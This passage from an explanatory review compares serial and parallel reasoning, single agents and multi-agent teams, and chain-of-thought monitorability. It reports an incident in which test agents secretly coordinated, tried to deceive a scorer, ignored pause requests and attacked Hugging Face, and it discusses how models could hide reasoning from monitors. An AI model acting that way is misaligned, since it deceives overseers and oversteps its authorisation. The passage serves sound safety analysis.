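Liu and colleagues used these results to propose the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They argue that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient" and progress in AI will require models to compute in more serial steps.

They define "inherently serial" too strictly for the five-cup problem to qualify. They call a problem parallel if circuits of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of log n, where n is the input size. Tracking cups counts as parallel because 1,024 swaps take only ten rounds. An inherently serial problem needs a depth that grows faster than any power of log n. They assume, as most theorists do, that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial.

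Liu and colleagues offer four families of examples. The first is the cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by a simple local rule. In one called Rule 110, each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, yet the system can carry out any computation. Predicting a cell after N updates therefore seems to require computing the updates one by one. The second is the motion of many interacting bodies, since an arrangement of colliding billiard balls can also act as a computer. The third is sequential decision making, for which they constructed cases where even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial.

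The argument is weakest for the fourth family, mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues note that one can draw a grade-school word problem as a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, and that evaluating such graphs in general is inherently serial. But a typical school problem has only a few dependent steps, so a network with dozens of layers may be deep enough to solve it without writing any of them out.

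The same gap affects the other families. A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case needs only a few very awkward instances, which people may rarely meet. A system of many bodies can simulate a computer, but astronomers can calculate where a single planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position in the years between. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may cover most instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate parallel answer may be good enough. With those concessions the hypothesis is plausible, but theory alone can't show which everyday tasks it applies to.

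Some of their experimental evidence doesn't separate depth from work either. A program that plays the board game Hex improves when it searches more positions, but a larger search involves more work as well as more steps. A comparison of networks that control a simulated humanoid is more convincing. A network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, which was sixteen times as wide.

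Liu and colleagues also found that taking many steps doesn't always make a system serial in their sense. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise in repeated passes, but if the network that removes the noise is within TC0, the whole process can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many passes. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output of fixed complexity.

### One long chain or many short ones

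A model with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long chain of thought or for several shorter ones that run in parallel, usually with a vote to choose the answer. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) measures both the total number of tokens and the number in the longest chain, which correspond roughly to work and depth. The parallel chains don't exchange messages, so this arrangement is simpler than a team of agents.

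Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that, on some problems about connections in graphs, it takes exponentially many short chains of reasoning to match one long one. Suppose a maze has ten forks, and one of the two branches at each fork soon reaches a dead end. A chain too short to turn back has to guess right ten times, so it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. A chain long enough to turn back needs to try at most 20 branches.

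Experiments on tasks with many dependent steps agree with this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a test of Gemma3 12B, an open model from Google, on a task that required correct execution over many turns. At each turn, the model either wrote a chain of thought or used the same number of tokens to produce short answers and vote among them. Voting helped only marginally, while chain of thought helped a lot.

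Long chains have also outperformed parallel attempts on hard problems in mathematics and programming. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) compared 256,000 tokens of sequential reasoning, with regular summaries, against a vote over 16 chains of 16,000 tokens each. A 4-billion-weight model did clearly better on olympiad-style questions when it reasoned sequentially. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model solved about 34 per cent of competitive programming problems with one attempt of some 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens, it solved about 49 per cent by repeatedly checking and revising one solution, and about 45 per cent by making parallel attempts.

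In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) made the broadest claim for longer chains. They tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks at equal token budgets. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat parallel voting in 95.6 per cent of configurations.

Other experiments found the opposite. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) extended a model's reasoning by telling it to wait and think more each time it was about to stop. At 16,000 tokens, parallel chains were about 22 per cent more accurate than this extended reasoning. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) asked models to answer the 30 questions of a 2025 mathematics competition repeatedly in sequence. Voting over independent answers did better, especially for models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, though each question is worth more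 than 3 percentage points on a test this small.

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a longer chain. A model that is told to continue after it has finished may have no useful step left, so it reconsiders a correct answer or repeats a wrong one. The programming model had errors to find, and the researchers had trained it to reason at length. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Sharma and Chopra's chains also revisited earlier attempts. But it does make a loss for "wait and think more" weak evidence against serial reasoning in general.

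How well voting works also depends on the difficulty of the question. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, a vote over enough samples will almost always be right. If it gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 35 per cent of the time, more samples make that wrong answer more likely to win. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the resulting plateau, where parallel sampling has solved the easy problems and each further one often needs exponentially more computing.

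Parallel sampling looks even better when answers can be checked, because one correct sample is then enough. If each sample has a 20 per cent chance of being right, ten independent samples include a right answer 89 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) counted a question as solved if any sample was correct. It tested two reasoning models, QwQ and R1-Distill-32B, and found that parallel sampling gained much more than revision for the same number of tokens. This measure is fair only when answers can be checked, as with a program that has reliable tests.

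Two methods that use the same number of tokens can also require different amounts of computation, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. One unbroken chain of 256,000 tokens compares about 16 times as many pairs as 16 chains of 16,000, so a comparison that matches only tokens favours the long chain. The shorter chains can also run at the same time, which is an advantage when speed matters. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that picking the best of several short answers could beat one full chain of thought in much less time.

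The results for mathematics are mixed and support Liu and colleagues less strongly than they suggest. They cite data from *L1* (2025), in which voting almost always did worse than a longer chain with the same token budget. But *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), an overview of such comparisons, reports that beyond a certain length a single chain does worse than parallel sampling, and that simple voting often beats more elaborate methods on single-turn reasoning tasks.

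The programming study got its best results by combining the two, with up to 16 parallel threads that each went through 16 rounds of checking and revision. This approach used as many as 7.6 million tokens per problem, over a hundred times the budget of the single attempt. Extra reasoning helps less reliably when a model has to act as well as answer. According to the overview, higher reasoning effort gave agents equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark.

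## Single agents and multi-agent systems compared, 2023–2026

Unlike parallel chains of thought, the model instances in a multi-agent system can divide a task and write to one another, so the designer has to decide how to organise them. In 2023 two research groups copied the organisation of a software company. ChatDev, by Chen Qian and colleagues, gave job titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester to instances of a language model, which designed, coded and tested a program by talking to one another. MetaGPT, by Sirui Hong and colleagues, used similar titles but had the agents hand over written documents, as a firm's standard procedures might require.

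The job titles in these systems make their organisational ideals explicit, whereas with connectionism one has to search letters or notebooks for them. To test whether imitating a company helps, one would give the same model the same tools and the same number of tokens, with and without the company structure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, criticise earlier comparisons for letting prompts, tools and budgets vary along with the architecture. Most also used tasks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model can answer in one go. More agents did help on HumanEval, where five reached 89 per cent, but Kim and colleagues attribute this to voting, which needs no job titles, so such results could not show that the company structure helped.

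### Debate and voting

In debate, another arrangement borrowed from human groups, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, found that debate did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as a vote over several answers from one model. Some debate systems improved a good deal when the researchers tuned their settings, especially how readily agents agreed with one another, and could then beat every other method tested. Debate is therefore not inherently worse, but a method that wins only after tuning should be compared with alternatives tuned as carefully.

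Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute the failures of debate to the agents' incentives. Agents write misleading messages to win when they have to defend opposing positions, and drop useful disagreements too soon when they have to agree. A protocol in which agents were asked for informative and truthful messages did better than earlier debate protocols at tasks such as finding errors.

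According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems also use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, often on questions the single agent had already got right, and they sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a single agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and debate uses four times as many tokens. If debate corrects 10 of the 30 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 70 right ones, the net gain is two correct answers.

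*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most used the same design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full messages and a vote decides the result. Researchers had adopted it "by convention rather than systematic comparison". This is fairly direct evidence that fashion has influenced the design of AI systems, and it is better evidence than anyone has found that fashion influenced the models of mind of the 1980s.

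### What failure counts can show

Mert Cemri and colleagues studied failures in teams more broadly in 2025. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that they examined seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks and found that gains over single agents were often minimal. Annotators read records of the runs and identified 14 types of failure. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one breakdown, about 42 per cent of failures came from the system's specification and design, such as unclear roles, and 37 per cent from misunderstandings between agents. The rest came from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

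Cemri and colleagues concluded that multi-agent systems (MAS) need more than better models, because "good MAS design requires organizational understanding" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Their data support their list of failures better than this diagnosis. The failures include ignoring the task description, repeating steps and forgetting earlier work, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without a count of the same failures in single agents, we can't tell how many the organisation caused. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the study, adds that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix the problems. Cemri and colleagues took this to mean that teams need deeper reorganisation, but it could also mean that organisation was not the main problem.

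Some failures are just formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the errors of AgentVerse, a system in which a model first chooses its own team of agents. The system ran on a fairly small model, with about 14 billion weights. On two question sets, 53 and 57 per cent of the errors occurred because the model did not write its output in the format the surrounding program required. A stronger model would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, however the agents were organised.

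A failure can also have several causes, so a breakdown that gives each failure a single cause is a simplification. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels per failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an engineer who knows a system's architecture still can't tell from Cemri's list which failures to expect. Finding out requires an experiment that changes only the architecture.

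### Four layouts and one budget

Kim and colleagues' study is the largest attempt at such an experiment. It compares a single agent, which thinks, acts and observes in one continuous loop, with four kinds of team:

- Independent. Three agents work separately, and a last step joins their answers together.
- Centralised. An orchestrator gives work to three agents, then checks and combines what they return. The three do not write to one another.
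- Decentralised. Three agents write to one another directly through three rounds of debate and settle on a consensus.
- Hybrid. An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange a limited number of direct messages.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that all require repeated interaction with an environment. One of the older models was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. Every layout had the same tools and task prompts.

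Kim and colleagues say they also matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but the match looks loose. Their settings allowed a single agent at most 10 steps, while three workers under an orchestrator could take 3 steps each in up to 5 rounds, or 45 in total. Kim and colleagues also report that centralised teams achieved only about a third as many successes per token as single agents. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate (46.3 and 46.6 per cent), the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. That is consistent with the reported match only if the match left out some tokens, perhaps those in the messages between agents.

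When a multi-agent team uses more tokens than a single agent, the extra tokens may explain a win, but they make a loss more striking.

### Finance and crafting

The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each layout completed. The figures for independent teams on the first three benchmarks are approximate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
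| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Teams did far better than single agents on finance, where centralised teams scored 0.631 against 0.349, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. They did far worse on crafting, where one agent scored 0.568 and the four team layouts scored between 0.170 and 0.346, with hybrid teams highest. Averaged over all benchmarks and layouts, teams made almost no difference (−0.3 per cent). Every type of team did slightly worse than a single agent in some areas, including software, the business that MetaGPT and ChatDev imitated.

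One of the crafting tasks is to make a diorite wall. A single agent looks up the recipe, which requires six pieces of diorite in a two-by-three arrangement, then places the diorite and crafts the wall. A centralised team split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single step to look up. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, and only that job was necessary. On finance questions, by contrast, one agent could read the news and regulations, another the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effects on the company's operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings.

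Amdahl's law explains part of the difference, because crafting is nearly all serial, while most of the reading for a finance question can be done in parallel. But the law predicts only that extra workers won't help with a serial task. They do harm only if coordinating them uses resources the task needs. Kim and colleagues say that messages used up tokens the agents needed for keeping track of the task. The diorite example shows waste more clearly than failure, though, since the third agent could still have made the wall. If teams still failed with a much larger token budget, the more likely explanation would be that no single agent saw the whole sequence.

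Kim and colleagues also scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and concluded that teams stop helping above about 0.40. Finance scored 0.407 and crafting 0.419, so the score cannot explain why teams gained the most on finance and lost the most on crafting. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components was how badly teams had done on the benchmark. The simpler explanation, that finance questions break into separate parts and crafting tasks don't, fits the results better, although the researchers reached it after seeing those results.

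Most of the gain on finance did not depend on central control. Independent teams, whose members never communicated, raised the score from 35 to about 55 per cent, roughly 70 per cent of the centralised teams' improvement. Parallel searching, or the extra tokens that came with it, accounts for that part. The orchestrator accounts for at most the remaining 8 points.

### How far the results generalise

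Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict how often a given combination would succeed. It explained about 37% of the variation in results held out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler model that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360. The detailed measures of coordination, such as how many messages agents sent and how much work they duplicated, therefore added almost no predictive power.

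The researchers say their most robust result is "capability saturation", meaning that teams stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Their model represents this effect with a term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. The term's p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no effect, was 0.004. But results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, and when the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The effect of the single agent's score on its own remained significant, but this shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams as well.

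Kim and colleagues offer separate support for the 45 per cent rule from the software and command-line benchmarks, where it fitted 15 of 16 cases. But each score on these benchmarks comes from only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. A model that scores high by chance as a single agent will tend to do worse in a team, which would produce the same pattern even without a ceiling. The averages in the table also fit the rule poorly. Decentralised teams gained a little on Workbench, where single agents scored well above the threshold, and centralised teams lost on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored below it.

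The statistical model was better at choosing between layouts than at predicting scores. It picked the best layout for 87 per cent of the combinations held out of the fitting, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which the researchers tested on web browsing. For all three, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid layout would be best.

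The age of the models matters too. The strongest in the main study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Results from newer models show no clear trend in the advantage of teams as single agents improve. The best team beat the single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each of the Gemini models. The best team size may also change. Kim and colleagues argue that communication overhead sets a hard limit beyond three or four agents, but in their test of teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

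### The 17-fold error figure

The result with the most obvious bearing on safety is that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams hold this to 4.4 times. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, so the number of failures could not even double, and the first figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also define a task-level figure, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates give

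independent: (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466) = 1.18

centralised: (1 − 0.463)/(1 − 0.466) = 1.01.

The ratio of team failure rates to single-agent failure rates varies much more between tasks than between team layouts. Independent teams failed 1.9 times as often as single agents on crafting, and centralised teams failed a little over half as often as single agents on finance.

The larger figures instead estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the record of each run. Strangely, this measure is highest for independent teams, whose members don't coordinate and for which the researchers recorded no coordination failures. It also didn't help predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.658). That test was weak because each layout had a single value for all six benchmarks, but it gives no reason to use 17.2 as an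 estimate of risk.

There is better evidence that an orchestrator catches certain mistakes. The rate at which agents failed to use facts they had already established was 24.1 per cent in independent teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. Contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 per cent. The coordination failure rate was 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams.

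But the comparison gives centralised teams an advantage, because the last step in an independent team only joined the three answers together, without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues chose this deliberately, to isolate the effect of working in parallel, but it means that centralised teams differed from independent ones in having an orchestrator that checked the work as well as assigning it. The results support checking, but they don't show that the checker also needs to assign the work. A checker that runs on the same model as the workers may also miss the same errors.

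A smaller experiment on web browsing also suggests that the orchestrator matters less than the workers. It tested three pairs of models, each made up of a strong and a weak model from the same company. In every pair, the team did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than the other way round. The differences were only 2 to 5 percentage points, so they may be due to chance.

### Why Anthropic found a large gain

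Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is much more favourable to teams. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research, sends out several subagents to search in parallel and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. When asked to name the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

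Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams were no better than single agents at browsing. The two results differ partly because a search for board members can be divided by company, while the browsing questions require information that is hard to find, where one clue may lead to the next.

Token budgets are probably the larger reason. Anthropic doesn't say that it gave the single agent as many tokens as the team. It reports that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the web-search test from which Kim's browsing benchmark derives, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to "spend enough tokens to solve the problem". That is a good reason to use a team when a task needs more tokens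 than one agent can handle, but it doesn't show that a team makes better use of the same budget.

Anthropic also reports drawbacks. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions. When a lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent waits for all its subagents to finish before continuing, so one slow search can delay the whole team. Anthropic says that teams are a poor fit for work with many dependencies, including most coding. A company that sells such a system has little reason to exaggerate its limits, so this admission deserves more weight than the 90 per cent figure.

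Comparisons with equal budgets mostly favour single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, not counting prompts and final answers, on questions that require chaining several facts. Single agents matched or beat teams across several model families. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites another 2026 study, by Xu and colleagues, in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved material as teams often did as well or better at much lower cost.

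The first of these papers explains its result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything one agent has read, and M the message it writes to another agent on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, and it usually contains less. An agent that reads only the message therefore starts at a disadvantage compared with one that has read everything.

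The theorem is certain, but it concerns the information available, not how well a model uses it. A model that loses track of a very long text may do better with a short, accurate summary. The theorem also assumes that one agent could have read everything, which isn't so when the material exceeds what a model can take in at once. Anthropic built its system for that situation. The studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. A single agent usually does as well as a team or better on chained questions when budgets are equal. Teams do better when the work divides into separate parts or is too large for one agent, provided someone will pay for the additional tokens.

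### Agents that were supposed to be alone

All of these studies assume that a team keeps the layout its designers gave it, but agents can change it themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' cybersecurity skills with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

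The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among these. Instead of solving the tasks, many of the agents looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. They had misunderstood the scorer, and according to OpenAI the effort did not improve their scores.

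These agents developed an organisation that nobody had assigned them. One agent started the board by asking for help. Another, which arrived about ten hours later, became a key coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its tasks often passed parts of them on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. The agents also adopted conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another.

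In Kim and colleagues' terms, the agents were meant to be independent but became something close to a hybrid team. The coordinator was influential but far from fully in control, since around nine-tenths of the assignments came from others. OpenAI describes agents that ignored requests to pause and interfered with one another's work. By Dijkstra's stricter standard, however, the system had a centre, because all the agents read from and wrote to the same store.

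The shared store may also explain how the group could grow so large. A group of 1,200 agents has about 719,000 possible pairs, far too many for every agent to write to every other, but an agent needs to post a message on a shared board only once. Computer scientists have long called this arrangement a blackboard system. Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they thought older versions' reliance on structured messages limited its use for language models.

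METR says that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group. This is consistent with the equal-budget studies, because the agents pooled the budgets of hundreds of separate runs and were searching for weaknesses, which many agents can do at once. But it shows that a modest average benefit on benchmarks is a poor guide to what a large group can do on a task that suits it.

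The risk also came partly from the agents' influence on one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had warned that a group can fail in ways its members would not. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that its next action was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded only the pause.

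OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which it allows agents to delegate and exchange messages. If so, training in one setup changed how the models behaved in another. This is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it from training records and did not compare models trained with and without multi-agent tasks. METR's account also has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, some of the activity was missing from their data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts. The count of 1,200 communicating agents is therefore approximate, but errors of this kind would not overturn the finding that agents communicated.

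People at OpenAI could have known earlier that the agents were not isolated. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the board existed or what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. The test's design assumed that the agents were separated, which had stopped being true weeks before the attack.

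## Opaque serial depth: how much reasoning an architecture can hide

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote to one another in words, so people at OpenAI could read the messages once they found them. Overseers can similarly use a second program to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that, for difficult tasks, the transformer's design makes this monitoring possible.

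Within one pass, information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a token that the next pass reads. A chain of reasoning too long for one pass therefore has to go through the written text. Korbak and colleagues compare this text to working memory, where people keep intermediate results, and say that humans can understand the text by default.

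### Serial steps and honest words

The argument depends on two separate claims: that dangerous tasks need long serial reasoning, and that the written steps mean what they say.

The theory of circuit depth described earlier supports the claim that some tasks need serial steps, but it doesn't show that dangerous tasks do. Korbak and colleagues think serial steps are probably necessary for harms that require planning and concealment, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's computers. They accept that other harms may take little reasoning, particularly as people hand over more high-stakes work to AI systems. For example, a system with authority to approve payments could approve a fraudulent one in a single pass.

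The architecture does not guarantee that a model's written steps accurately describe its reasoning. A model could use ordinary words as a private code, or write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. The main reason to expect the written steps to be accurate is that models start by learning to predict human text, so they tend to use words as people do. That expectation is reasonable, but later training could change how a model uses words. People's reports of their own thinking can also mislead, as Sternberg's memory experiment suggested.

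Models also write out a lot of reasoning that they don't need to. When they exploit a flaw in a test, for instance, they often say so first, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from this habit and how much from models needing to write out their reasoning. The habit is a less reliable basis for monitoring, because a model could lose it without losing any ability.

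### Counting the steps between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the claim about serial steps measurable by defining opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. In the earlier example of a 60-layer network, writing 100 tokens allows up to 6,000 consecutive layers of computation, but an overseer gets a readable token after every 60 layers.

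Layers are a poor unit of depth because it is often unclear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat the network as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. A gate adds one to the length of any path through it. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n levels of gates, rounded up.

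Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies its activation function, which makes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at once (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies its activation function (1 step), which makes 4.
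- The output unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 47 operations in total. Widening both hidden layers to 1,024 units would multiply the number of operations by more than 40,000 but raise the depth only to 25. Parallel work therefore has almost no effect on the measure.

Formally, a network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights, because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every possible input could be shallower than the network. Finding the shallowest allowed circuit is probably impractical, so they measure the longest path in the calculation the network actually performs. This gives an upper bound, since a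 shallower circuit might exist.

The bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models were calculated by hand, with every token treated as readable. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Bound | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

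In the smallest model, 22 of the layers attend to only the last 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 each when it is 32,768 tokens long. Reading the input and producing the output add 48, for a total of 4,490. The length of the text has little effect on this total, since going from a single token to the maximum adds only 120.

### Recurrence, latent thoughts and memory

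The formulas below show how the bound grows in different designs. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of values that represent each token. The examples assume 60 layers, 65,536 tokens and 4,096 values per token. Because the formulas leave out constant factors, the examples are useful only for comparison with one another.

| Design | Growth of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
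| Standard transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 1,680 |
| Network with recurrent blocks | O((L + T) log D) | 787,152 |
| Latent chain of thought with K steps | O(LK(log T + log D)) | 16.8 million for K = 10,000 |
| Unreadable long-term memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | None |

Each transformer layer adds up information over at most T positions and D values, in a number of steps proportional to log T and log D. A computational path ends after L layers, when the model produces a token. In a recurrent network, a path can also run from the hidden state at one token to the hidden state at the next. It can do this T times without going through any written tokens, so doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the bound on opaque serial depth.

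A latent chain of thought is reasoning without written tokens. In COCONUT, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer for another pass. If people can't read those states, the opaque path runs through every pass, and its length is limited only by the number of passes the model makes before it answers.

Unreadable memory removes even that limit. A model that stores activations from one task can load them in the next, compute further and store the result. An item in such a memory could result from any number of earlier tasks, none of which left a readable record.

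### DiffusionGemma, at 28.6 times or 1.1

These calculations depend heavily on which points count as readable, and nobody has precisely defined "readable." Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, and whether training shaped that information mainly to resemble human language.

The choice matters a lot for Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. People can read the tokens, but by default they can't read the blended vectors.

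*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the bound for both cases. If the blends are unreadable, the longest opaque path runs through all 48 rounds and the bound is 608,016. The Gemma 4 model with the same underlying design, which writes one token at a time, has a bound of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's is 28.6 times as large. If the blends are readable, the path ends after one round and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would cut the larger bound to about a third.

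To find out which figure is right, Engels and colleagues limited the blends to information about tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. The researchers then examined these tokens for 800 prompts. Even in the first rounds, more than 85 per cent of them matched or resembled the token that the model finally wrote at that position or within ten positions of it.

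This is decent evidence that the blends mostly hold guesses about the final text, but the matching test is easy to pass, since a comma or a "the" will often match a neighbour by chance. The altered model's success shows that those tasks didn't require the extra information, but the ordinary model might still use it. A developer who wanted to rely on the lower figure would therefore be safer deploying the altered version.

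Reading the intermediate tokens may also be necessary. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it, so the finished text left out an essential step in the reasoning.

### A standard that works before training

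Such tests need a finished model, by which time the developer has paid for it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule that developers can apply beforehand. They call a model's outputs "natural-language-rooted", and therefore readable, if they meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to imitate material that people understand, such as text, code or images, and the outputs began as samples of that kind.
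- Virtually all the possible outputs are tokens that got their meaning from this early training. Latent vectors fail this condition, and so do new tokens that the model invents a use for.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data, such as a code for its own activations.

They add that training must not pass error signals backwards through the outputs, as back-propagation does between layers. Doing so would adjust the outputs to suit the next stage of the network, regardless of what the words mean to people.

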